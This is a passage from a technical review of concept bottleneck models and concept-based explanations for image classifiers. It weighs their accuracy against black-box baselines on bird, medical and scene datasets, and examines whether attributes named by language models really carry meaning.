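The concept embedding model was nearly four points more accurate than the black-box classifier on both datasets. Its lead over an ordinary CBM was largest on synthetic tasks. When the label depended on whether exactly one of two attributes was present, the soft CBM scored 51.4%, close to chance, and the concept embedding model scored 99.2%. The attributes fully determined the label in this task, but a linear label predictor cannot express the rule with one score per attribute. The concept embedding model's vectors gave the predictor additional values to use.

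The researchers claim, based on these results and a measure of interpretability, that their model goes beyond the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The accuracy comparison favours their model because the black-box classifier trained without attribute annotations. The black-box classifier's 73.4% is also well below the 82.5% that Koh and colleagues reached on the same birds with a different network and training settings. Even Koh and colleagues' joint CBM reached 80.1%, so the concept embedding model's lead shows only that it beat this particular baseline.

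The interpretability claim relies on an alignment score, which measures whether images with similar vectors for an attribute also share the same annotation. On the CUB bird photographs, the concept embedding model scored 86.1 and the soft CBM 80.8. The black-box classifier scored 82.1, even though it was trained without attribute annotations. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because some attributes occur mainly in certain species, so a network that groups photographs by species also groups them by attribute. A high score on CUB therefore doesn't show that a "white wings" vector describes only the wings, and the researchers found that among white-winged birds these vectors clustered by species. When they trained the concept embedding model with only 28 of the 112 attributes, its accuracy barely changed, at 76.8%, so much of the information the label predictor uses probably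 doesn't correspond to any named attribute.

### Measuring reliance on a side channel

In a concept embedding model, two photographs with identical attribute scores can have different vectors and so receive different labels. Debot and Marra therefore classify it as a side-channel model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue instead that all information flows through the attributes, because the annotations supervise the whole vector. But the annotation for a bird's crest constrains only one probability, which the model computes from 32 numbers, so much of what those numbers encode remains unconstrained.

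Debot and Marra proposed a measure of this reliance in October 2025. An evaluator runs the model twice on each image, once normally and once with the side channel fixed at a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images that get the same label both times.

In the earlier bird example without the crest, species A got 1.65 points from its attributes and 0.6 from the side channel, for a total of 2.25 against B's 2.00. If the side channel's average contribution to A is 0.1, A gets only 1.75 in the second run, so B wins and this photograph would lower the score. If 600 of 1,000 test photographs keep their label, the score is 60%. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for such a result, but the inequality it uses gives about 56% to 64%.

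The score is easy to misread when one label is very common. Suppose a model labels 80% of faces as young, and fixing the side channel makes it label every face as young. The score is then 80%, even though the attributes have no influence on the labels once the side channel is fixed.

Debot and Marra tested five side-channel designs, including concept embedding models, on two datasets. The first, CelebA, has about 200,000 images of faces. The models had to predict whether annotators had marked a person as male, young or attractive, and the remaining attributes do not fully determine these labels. In the second, MNIST-Addition, the models predict the sum of two handwritten digits. The attributes identify the digits, so they fully determine the sum. Debot and Marra rounded the attribute scores and did not use the label error to train them, which makes it harder for the scores to carry hidden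 information.

Models trained only for accuracy relied substantially on the side channel, even on the digits, where a flexible label predictor needs only the attributes. The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss for differences between the two runs. With this penalty, models with flexible label predictors could reach high accuracy on the digits without relying on the side channel. Models whose label predictor was limited to roughly linear rules could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, because they had been using it to obtain combinations of attributes that their label predictor couldn't compute. One rule-based model came close to perfect on both measures once the researchers gave it better rules.

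The trade-off was more gradual for the faces, where the weight of the penalty determines how much accuracy a developer gives up for independence. Debot and Marra present it mainly as curves, but they give exact figures for a model with a linear label predictor. The most accurate version with the penalty reached 84.75%, against 84.94% without it. With the penalty, the largest weights for "young" belonged to attributes such as grey hair, whereas without it many of the largest belonged to unnamed values. At least some of the reliance on the side channel could therefore be removed with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing all of it could reduce accuracy more, because the comparison uses the most accurate model of each kind and not the most independent.

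### Medical images since 2025

Recent medical studies show that attribute models can be either more or less accurate than black-box classifiers. The studies usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, and is 0.5 for guessing.

The attribute models were clearly ahead in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026), which used 40,083 x-rays with 11 attributes (findings such as an enlarged heart) to predict six labels, such as pneumonia. A radiologist decided in advance which diseases the model may link to which findings. The model learns how likely each disease is to produce each finding, then applies Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the predicted findings. For example, if pneumonia alone would cause opacities with probability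 0.6, heart failure with probability 0.5 and anything else with probability 0.1, a patient with both diseases shows opacities with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.82.

This model reached an average AUC of 0.797. An attribute model with a decision tree as its label predictor reached 0.736, and a black-box classifier built on the same image network reached 0.683. Part of the lead may come from the data, because the researchers used lists of phrases to extract both attributes and diagnoses from the same written reports. Two of the attributes, "infection" and "pneumonitis" (inflammation of the lung), almost name the diagnosis of pneumonia. The black-box classifier was also trained without the attribute annotations, so the comparison has the same weakness as the knee comparison.

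An attribute model did somewhat worse than a black-box classifier on mammograms, including images from another hospital. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested a model that scores a mass for three types of edge, or margin, then predicts malignancy from these scores using one weight per type. A spiculated margin, with spikes radiating outwards, counts strongly towards cancer. The researchers had trained this model and the black-box network VGG-16 on images from Duke University, and tested both on images from Duke and Emory University.

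| AUC | Duke | Emory |
|---|---|---|
| Malignancy, attribute model | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Malignancy, VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Margin type, attribute model | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Margin type, VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The differences in malignancy AUC are uncertain because there are only 78 test images from Duke and 103 from Emory. Each model's confidence intervals for the two hospitals overlap. The drop in margin AUC is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

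In use, such differences could mean more false alarms. Moffett and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it missed fewer than 20% of the cancers at Duke. At Emory, both models then recognised 26 of the 27 malignant images, but the attribute model wrongly flagged 65 of the 76 benign ones, compared with 43 for VGG-16.

An earlier experiment had suggested that attributes might help with images from a new source. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The black-box classifier's error rose to 62.7%, while the CBMs' errors were between 48% and 50%. An attribute such as black wings occurs in several species, so it appeared against several backgrounds in training, and any one background was a poor cue for it.

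The move from Duke to Emory changed the x-ray machines, the patients and the radiologists who labelled the images, and such differences can affect the attribute scores themselves. Moffett and colleagues found that the attribute model's responses came almost entirely from the marked region around the mass, so reliance on the background doesn't explain its losses.

Attribute models for lung scans can also lose accuracy on a new collection. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, combined eight attributes with a side channel. Their model's AUC fell from 0.944 on the original collection to 0.787 on a separate one. These figures don't show whether a black-box classifier would have lost as much. The task was also easier than clinical practice, because the researchers left out nodules that radiologists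 had rated as intermediate. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that existing methods for adapting such models to new sources need further training or the help of a vision-language model.

The size of the accuracy gap on birds therefore does not carry over to medicine. Attribute models matched or beat black-box classifiers on the knee and chest x-rays, where the attributes come close to defining the label. On the mammograms, the attribute model had only three margin types for distinguishing malignant masses from benign ones, and it scored lower than the black-box classifier at both hospitals. The chest x-ray test used favourable labels and the mammogram test used few images, so neither result gives a reliable estimate of the gap in clinical use.

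### Accurate labels that do not depend on the named attributes

Equal accuracy doesn't show that a model predicted its label from the attributes. Koh and colleagues' most accurate bird model was the network with separate outputs, whose label doesn't depend on its attribute predictions.

A model that predicts the label only from attribute scores can also be accurate for reasons other than the attributes those scores are named after. At Emory, the mammography model's margin scores matched the radiologists' annotations poorly, with an AUC of 0.50 for indistinct margins, which is no better than guessing. But the same scores predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.74. Moffett and colleagues point out that one radiologist labelled the Duke images and several labelled the Emory ones, and that radiologists agree only moderately about margins. The model may have recognised margins correctly by the Duke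 radiologist's standard, or its scores may have responded to some other sign of cancer in the mass. The malignancy AUC of 0.74 is compatible with both, but in the second case "spiculated margin" is a false explanation of the diagnosis.

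## Accuracy with attributes named by language models

In the comparisons so far, people chose the attributes and usually also annotated the images. Few datasets have such annotations, so since 2022 researchers have used pretrained models for both steps. Given the name of each class, a language model such as GPT-3 lists phrases that describe it, such as "a red head" for a woodpecker. A vision-language model then scores how well each phrase matches each image, and a linear label predictor learns to predict the class from these scores.

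Most of these systems use the vision-language model CLIP, which turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Because CLIP was trained on captioned images, an image and a text that fits it have similar embeddings. To score a photograph of a bird for "a red head", the system multiplies the embeddings of the photograph and the phrase number by number and adds up the products. A high score means that CLIP matches the phrase to the photograph, but the match may be due to something other than the bird's head.

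The usual black-box baseline is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that learns the label directly from the image embedding. It uses the same image encoder as the attribute-based classifier, so any difference in accuracy comes from using the phrases. A network trained end to end for the task might be more accurate than the probe, so the gap to the best available classifier can be larger.

### Label-free CBMs and LaBo

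In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) showed how to turn any trained image network into a CBM without attribute annotations. They asked GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed phrases that were longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or another phrase, or not matched well by CLIP to any training images. This left 211 phrases for the 200 bird species in CUB and 4,505 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

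A label-free CBM uses CLIP's scores only as training targets. The method keeps the original network fixed and adds a linear layer with one unit per phrase. It trains each unit to respond most strongly to the images that CLIP scores highly for its phrase, and drops the phrase if the unit's responses don't match CLIP's scores closely enough on held-out images. It trains the label predictor last, with a penalty that sets most of the predictor's weights to zero and leaves 25 to 35 phrases per class.

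The developers compared their model with the original network and with a sparse version of that network. Their model and the sparse version both have 25 to 35 weights per class, but the sparse version applies them to the network's unnamed features. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures of everyday objects, and Places365 contains scenes.

| Accuracy | Original network | Sparse version | Label-free CBM |
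|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

Oikarinen and colleagues' concept bottleneck model (CBM) was 2.4 to 5.0 percentage points less accurate than the original network on every dataset. Compared with the sparse version of that network, it was more accurate on three datasets and less accurate on two. Their conclusion that the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy holds only for the comparison with the sparse version.

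Some of the loss comes from missing attributes. When Oikarinen and colleagues examined the ImageNet model's mistakes, they found that no phrase in the list was sufficient for some classes, such as snake species that differ in fine patterns that are hard to describe. Other mistakes came from wrong scores or wrong weights, and some apparent mistakes were due to wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset. Changing 10 of the 4.5 million weights by hand corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%.

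*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) used much longer lists. Its system, LaBo, collects 500 sentences per class from GPT-3, splits them into short phrases and removes the class names. It then picks 50 phrases per class (10,000 in total for CUB), preferring phrases that match images of only a few classes and that together cover many aspects of the class. LaBo feeds CLIP's scores to the label predictor without training a layer in between. The predictor's weights for each class are positive and add up to 1, and they start higher for the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for that class.

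Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe on 11 datasets, using different amounts of training data:

| Training images per class | LaBo | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.35% | 51.69% |
| 2 | 68.10% | 65.13% |
| 4 | 72.08% | 72.33% |
| 8 | 76.19% | 77.38% |
| 16 | 79.11% | 81.53% |
| all | 85.72% | 87.38% |

LaBo's average lead of 1.5 points comes entirely from the first two rows. With one image per class, GPT-3's descriptions supply knowledge that the probe cannot learn. The probe is more accurate from four images onwards, which is expected if restricting a model helps mainly when data are scarce.

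The choice of phrases made little difference to accuracy. With all the training data, LaBo reached 85.71% with its selection method and 85.06% with phrases drawn at random from GPT-3's candidates. A label-free CBM for CIFAR-10 reached 86.26% with all the phrase filters and 86.56% without any.

LaBo's phrases also fit the images poorly. Yang and colleagues asked online workers which images were described by the five highest-weighted phrases for 20 classes in each dataset. On average, workers chose 24.0% of the images from a phrase's own class, and only 14.1% of the images among the ten that CLIP scored highest for the phrase. The low resolution of the CIFAR pictures explains part of this, and on ImageNet the workers rated LaBo's phrases well above phrases taken from WordNet or Wikipedia. But if people can't see what a phrase describes in the images that score highest for it, the score probably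 doesn't measure that attribute.

### Discovering features before naming them

A language model may list attributes that the image encoder cannot detect. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, therefore reversed the order and looked for features that CLIP already represents before giving them names. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each embedding into a much longer list of values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. Each value multiplies a fixed direction in the embedding space, and the sum of the results should match the original. Training minimises

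‖rebuilt embedding − original embedding‖² + λ × (sum of the values)

where a larger λ leaves fewer values active. To name a feature, the method compares its direction with the text embeddings of 20,000 common English words and takes the closest. In one example, a photograph activates features named "colorful", "spheres" and "fence", and the label predictor chooses "ball pit". The same features serve for several datasets, each with its own label predictor.

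This procedure always returns a name, even when no word fits. Rao and colleagues asked people whether the images that activate a feature most strongly have something in common. People judged the features more consistent than CLIP's own units, but less so as the match between direction and word weakened.

*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some odd examples from bird photographs. For one bird, the strongest features were "Sparrow", "Debian" and "Turkmenistan". Zhao and colleagues chose these examples themselves while presenting a competing model, so they don't show how common such names are.

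In tests, the Discover-then-Name model reached 73.1% accuracy on ImageNet and 66.6% on CUB, against 72.6% and 67.4% for a linear probe on the same encoder. The accuracies should be similar because the autoencoder is trained to preserve the encoder's embedding. Shuffling the attribute names would not change the model's accuracy.

### Random words as attributes

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested whether the meaning of the phrases matters. They used CLIP to score images of CUB birds against three kinds of phrase: attributes from GPT-3, random combinations of one to five English words, and one to three random colours followed by "wings". They then trained a linear label predictor on each set of scores.

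With 512 phrases, random words worked as well as GPT-3's attributes. The random words did not lose much accuracy when the number was halved to 256, but with 64 their accuracy fell sharply, far below that of the GPT-3 attributes.

A long list of phrases can therefore produce an accurate classifier even if none of them describes a bird. LaBo uses 10,000 phrases for CUB, so its accuracy is no evidence that birds' attributes determine its labels. The result with 64 phrases is more encouraging because the content of the phrases mattered in that case.

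### Why the names can stop mattering

Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image embedding, and the phrase sets the weights. With enough different phrases, anyone who knows all the scores can solve for the embedding. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and a linear probe gives a species the total "2 × first number − second number". A photograph with the embedding (3, 1) gets a total of 5. A label predictor can reach the same total from the scores for either of two phrase lists:

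| Phrases | Phrase embeddings | Scores | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red wing", "crest" | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 4, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 5 |
| "trackpad", "jurisprudence" | (1, 0), (1, 2) | 3, 5 | 2.5, −0.5 | 5 |

The totals agree for every other photograph too, because both sets of weights reproduce the probe's formula. In general, let v be an embedding of D numbers and let T be the matrix whose rows are the phrase embeddings, so the scores are s = Tv. If T has D linearly independent rows, it has a left inverse T⁺ with v = T⁺s. A probe with weights U computes Uv, which equals (UT⁺)s. The label predictor therefore matches the probe exactly when its weights are UT⁺, whatever the phrases mean.

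The embeddings in Yan and colleagues' experiment had 512 numbers. They suggest that random words work because their embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another, so 512 of them preserve almost all the information. Right angles aren't necessary in principle, as the second row of the table shows. But if the phrase embeddings are almost parallel, as they may be for "red wings" and "yellow wings", the label predictor needs large weights to exploit the small differences between scores, and large weights are hard to learn from limited data. With only 64 phrases, most of the 512 dimensions are lost, and accuracy starts to depend on which ones remain.

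*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in label-free CBMs and calls it the *linearity problem*. Such a model uses one matrix to turn the embedding into scores and another to turn the scores into a label. These two matrices are equivalent to one, so the model is a linear probe written in two steps. Tapli and colleagues trained linear CBMs on 100 ImageNet classes, with either random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law as the attributes. Both versions were more than 85% accurate, compared with 91.30% for a linear probe.

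The algebra shows that a linear CBM cannot do more than a linear probe, but some lists of phrases are still better than others, as the 64 random words show. The choice of phrases becomes irrelevant only if the list is long enough and the weights are free enough to reproduce the probe.

Tapli and colleagues compute the scores with a small non-linear network so that the two steps no longer reduce to one matrix. On the 100 ImageNet classes, this model reached 85.47% accuracy with relevant phrases and roughly 25 points less with random strings. The phrases now affect accuracy, but about 60% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the scores for meaningless strings evidently carry a lot of information about the class. The developers call for further tests of whether their models pass label information outside the named attributes.

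They also propose a check that a developer can run before training. For each image, it takes the 100 highest phrase scores, converts them into shares that add up to 1, and computes their entropy. The entropy is ln 100, or about 4.61, if all 100 phrases have equal shares, and lower if a few phrases stand out. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the average was 3.66 for GPT-3's phrases, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB, even the attributes that people chose for birds scored 4.31, not far below the 4.55 of random strings. A low value shows that the scores are selective, but not that they are correct.

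### How far sparsity helps

Copying the linear probe usually requires many weights. Suppose the species in the two-number example may use only one phrase. A weight of 1.25 on "red wing" gives the right total of 5 for the first photograph. But a photograph with the embedding (1, 3) also scores 4 for "red wing", so it also gets 5, although the probe gives it −1. With few weights, the label predictor has to use phrases that are individually useful.

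In 2024, Srivastava, Yan and Weng introduced the model VLG-CBM and a measure called the number of effective attributes, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. If three species use 4, 6 and 5 phrases, the number is 5, whether the full list has 20 phrases or 10,000. A label-free CBM has 25 to 35 effective attributes. In LaBo every phrase has a positive weight for every class, so on CUB all 10,000 are effective. Comparing accuracy at the same effective number, such as 5, prevents a model from gaining an advantage by adding up more scores. Zhao and colleagues object that matching the number requires changes to training and extra tuning.

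The number of attributes also affects how much of a decision an explanation can show. For one bird photograph in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, LaBo's five strongest phrases contributed 0.05 to the total and all the others together contributed 4.12, so an explanation that lists only those five accounts for about 1% of the total. For the same photograph, VLG-CBM's strongest phrase, "red or orange beak", contributed 11.40, and the phrases outside its top five contributed nothing.

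Sparsity is a limited safeguard. Tapli and colleagues included a penalty for non-zero weights in their training objective, and random strings still gave high accuracy, so a penalty may not be enough unless it keeps the number of non-zero weights small. In a list of thousands of random strings, some will match the images of a class by chance, and the label predictor can select those. Sparsity also doesn't limit the information in a single score. In the earlier four-species example, one wing score was enough to identify every species.

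In the sparse comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, with 25 to 35 weights per class, classifiers using named phrases were more accurate than those using the network's unnamed features on three of five datasets. This result also doesn't show whether the meaning of the phrases was responsible, which would require a comparison with random words at the same sparsity.

Yan and colleagues instead shortened the whole list. Their method first learns a small number of directions in the embedding space that separate the classes and stay close to the region where phrase embeddings lie. It then replaces each direction with the nearest phrase from GPT-3's list. With 32 phrases for all 200 bird species, the classifier was right 60.27% of the time, compared with 65.17% with 312 phrases. When it used CLIP scores for 32 of the attributes that people had designed for CUB, it was right 28.69% of the time.

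A list of 32 phrases is short enough for a person to check, unlike a list of 10,000. But the method first chooses directions that separate species and then looks for a phrase near each one, so the phrase may describe the direction badly.

### The accuracy gap in 2026

The remaining gap depends heavily on the pretrained models. Tapli and colleagues tried to narrow it by training the label predictor both to predict the correct labels and to match the outputs of a linear probe. This raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47% on the 100 ImageNet classes, where the probe reached 91.30%, and from 33.64% to 35.44% on Places365, where the probe reached 47.33%.

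They then changed the image encoder and the vision-language model that supplies the target scores:

| Image encoder | Linear probe | CBM with SAIL scores | CBM with SigLIP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 85.56% | 90.12% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 93.56% | 96.14% |

With the same image encoder, ResNet-50, the gap was 5.7 points when SAIL scored the phrases and 1.2 points when SigLIP did. With the stronger Perception Encoder as the image encoder and SigLIP scoring the phrases, it was 0.4 points. Tapli and colleagues also report 92.50% on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.82% for LaBo and 65.13% for the label-free CBM. Their CIFAR-100 model used the Perception Encoder and the older models did not, so the comparison is weak evidence about the methods.

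Zhao and colleagues ran several methods on the same encoder, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. In their own model, GPT-4o proposes attributes from the class name and a few photographs. The system merges phrases that match the same images and lets related classes share them, so "two wings" can describe both birds and aeroplanes. The means below cover 11 datasets.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Mean number of attributes |
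|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 76.3% | none |
| LaBo | 75.1% | 7,900 |
| Label-free CBM | 72.2% | 718 |
| Discover-then-Name | 76.3% | 8,192 |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 732 |
| Partially shared CBM | 78.4% | 545 |

These mean accuracies are averages of the results that Zhao and colleagues list for each dataset. They differ from the averages printed in the paper, most of all for LaBo, where the printed average is 72.8%.

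The partially shared CBM was more accurate than the linear probe on all 11 datasets, but it was also trained with more information. An image is labelled as showing an attribute only if its class is on the attribute's list and a different version of CLIP gives the image-attribute pair a high enough score. The attribute labels therefore contain the class label, plus information from a second image encoder that the probe never received. On CIFAR-10, for example, "horizontal stabilizers" belongs only to aeroplanes, so the unit with that name learns to respond to aeroplanes that CLIP scores highly for the phrase, which it could do without detecting the tail.

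In another of their experiments, accuracy rose sharply when each class could have one attribute of its own instead of none, and levelled off after two. This fits the concern, because an attribute used by only one class can serve as a second label for that class, though it may also describe something that distinguishes it.

Zhao and colleagues reward shorter lists by dividing accuracy by (logₖ m)^0.25, where m is the number of attributes and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no attributes that could distinguish all the classes. For 200 species, k is 8. A model with 512 attributes and 70.1% accuracy would score 53.3, and one with 64 attributes and the same accuracy would score 58.9. The penalty for extra attributes is mild, and the formula does not measure whether the attributes' scores match their names.

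### Machine-made labels against human labels

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared attribute labels from vision-language models with existing reference labels on three datasets: CUB, CelebA (celebrity faces) and Shapes3D (computer-generated pictures of simple objects). All models received the same list of attributes for each dataset, so differences in which attributes a language model might have proposed did not affect the results.

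Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description and marks them with a box, supplies the attribute labels for VLG-CBM. Its labels were good only on CUB, where its precision was 0.97 (nearly every attribute it reported was present) and its recall was 0.90 (it found most of the attributes that were present). Precision and recall fell to 0.56 and 0.54 on CelebA, and to 0.18 and 0.64 on Shapes3D. CLIP's precision was 0.53 on CUB, 0.58 on CelebA and 0.32 on Shapes3D. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic pictures in Shapes3D differ too much from the models' training data, since colours and shapes should otherwise be easy.

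Even good agreement on CUB may not show that a model found the attributes in the photograph. A third model, LLaVA, had a precision of 0.92 there, but its prompt included the class name, so it may have predicted the attributes from the species name instead.

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on these labels. The table lists each model's F1 score for the label (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1), followed by its average AUC for the attributes.

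| Label F1 / attribute AUC | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human or built-in labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

An average attribute score of 0.25 is puzzling because it is worse than guessing and would mean that the scores tend to rank images in the wrong order. The paper doesn't explain this, and the figures are safer to use for ranking the models than as exact measurements. The CBM trained on reference labels had the best attribute scores on every dataset.

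A model's accuracy on labels often didn't match its accuracy on attributes. On CelebA, where the task was to predict whether a person is male or female, all three models with machine-made attribute labels predicted the label better than the ordinary CBM but had much worse attribute scores. Debole and colleagues also measured leakage by testing whether the predicted attributes reveal more about the label than the true ones do. On a scale from 0 to 1, VLG-CBM scored 0.92 on CelebA and the ordinary CBM scored 0.41. On CUB, all the models scored 0.10 or less, though the measure tends to be low for any model that predicts the labels badly.

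Debole and colleagues attribute LaBo's poor result on CUB mainly to its image encoder, which, unlike those of the other models, had no extra training on birds. The result also fits the argument about long lists, since LaBo had 112 phrases here instead of thousands, and they suggest that a larger list lets a model retain more information about the label.

Machine-made labels led to fairly accurate attribute scores in only one case, VLG-CBM on CUB. That model predicted the species less accurately than the label-free CBM, whose attribute scores were far worse. A developer choosing between the two by species accuracy would have picked the model with the less trustworthy explanations.

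## Attribute explanations fitted to an existing classifier

A post-hoc explanation leaves the classifier and its accuracy unchanged, but the explanation may be unfaithful because nothing in training required the classifier to use the attributes that the analyst looks for.

The attributes may also be hard to recover from the network. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to read the knee attributes from a black-box classifier's activations. The probes' estimates correlated with the radiologists' annotations at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.84 for the scores from the team's bottleneck models.

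### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network's "zebra" output depends on stripes. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped side.

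Let a be the layer's activations for one image, v the vector scaled to length 1, and h(a) the zebra logit that the rest of the network computes from a. The network's sensitivity to stripes on that image is the directional derivative

S = lim as ε → 0 of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

With only two activations, a gradient of (3, −1) and a vector of (0.8, 0.6) give S = 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. A step of 0.01 towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit by about 0.018. The TCAV score for the whole class is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 90 of 100 images, the score is 0.9.

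Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep an attribute only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one network, this test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras at some layers.

The TCAV score counts only the sign of S, so it can be 0.9 even when the effects are tiny. It doesn't measure the share of decisions that an attribute explains, and Kim and colleagues don't report that share. If h is linear, as it usually is after a network's last hidden layer, the gradient is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1.

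To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, with captions of varying reliability. They then removed the captions and measured how well each network still classified the pictures, which showed whether it had relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers. But a crest is harder to separate from the species that has it than a caption is from a picture, because the crest and the species tend to occur together.

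A vector can also capture other features that its example pictures share. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example pictures contained suits and ties.

### Splitting a prediction into named and unnamed parts

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measures how many of a classifier's outputs can be reproduced from attributes. The method needs images with yes-or-no attribute labels. It first trains a sparse linear model to predict the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct, from the attribute labels alone. It then holds this model fixed and adds a second linear model, which receives a small number of unnamed combinations of the network's features. The attribute model is trained first because a model trained on attributes and features together could copy the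 network's last layer and ignore the attributes.

When a scene-recognition network only had to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes, an explanation using six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of its outputs. A linear model with access to all the network's features reproduced 97.7%, the upper bound. With 16 kinds of scene, the attributes reproduced only 46.2%, against an upper bound of 78.0%. Adding eight unnamed features raised the share to over 75%.

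Although the average was 46.2%, the attributes reproduced 99.0% of the "home or hotel" outputs and none of the outputs in seven other categories. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that one reason for this difference is that homes were overrepresented in the images they used.

For birds, the attributes reproduced 26.6% of an ordinary network's outputs and 29.4% of those from a jointly trained CBM by Koh and colleagues. The researchers conclude that attributes fall far short of fully explaining even a model designed to be interpretable. Noisy annotations may account for part of the shortfall. Class-level attribute lists nearly identify the species, so a linear model trained on them should reproduce far more than 29.4%. The low figure suggests that the annotations came from individual workers, who often disagreed.

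When the share is high, the method shows that the attributes are enough to predict the network's output, but not that the network uses them. For example, if nearly all outdoor photographs contain sky, "sky" predicts the output even if the network relies on daylight.

### The same classifier explained with two datasets

The analyst also has to choose the images that define the attributes. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much this choice matters by explaining one scene classifier twice, once with 19,733 labelled images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from Pascal. They repeated the comparison with three explanation methods.

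The simplest method was a sparse linear model like the first step of ELUDE. The strongest attributes for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Missing labels can't fully explain the difference, because Pascal has a label for grandstands, which appeared in the Pascal-based explanation of "auto showroom".

Another method names individual units of the network after the attribute they respond to most. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names depending on whether the dataset was ADE20k or Pascal. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

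For concept activation vectors, the researchers compared the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for each of 32 attributes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was about 0.08 (the paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087). Each vector still detected its attribute well in its own dataset, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. Good detection is therefore not enough to identify which direction represents the attribute, and the sensitivity, a directional derivative, depends on the direction used. For example, if the gradient is (1, 0), the sensitivity is 1 for the vector (1, 0) and 0 for the vector (0, 1).

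Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the datasets' contents are the cause. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The researchers recommend defining attributes with images that resemble the classifier's training data.

They also found that attributes are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This casts doubt on the idea that the network first recognises the attributes and then infers the room, but doesn't refute it, since several unreliable cues can together produce a reliable decision. The comparison also favours the classes, because the researchers predicted the attributes with linear models on top of a network trained for a different task.

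### Changing one attribute and watching the output

A more direct test is to change an attribute in the image and run the classifier again. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, a system that does this with a generative network. The network rebuilds a photograph from a list of numbers, some of which each control one visible property, such as how far a cat's mouth is open.

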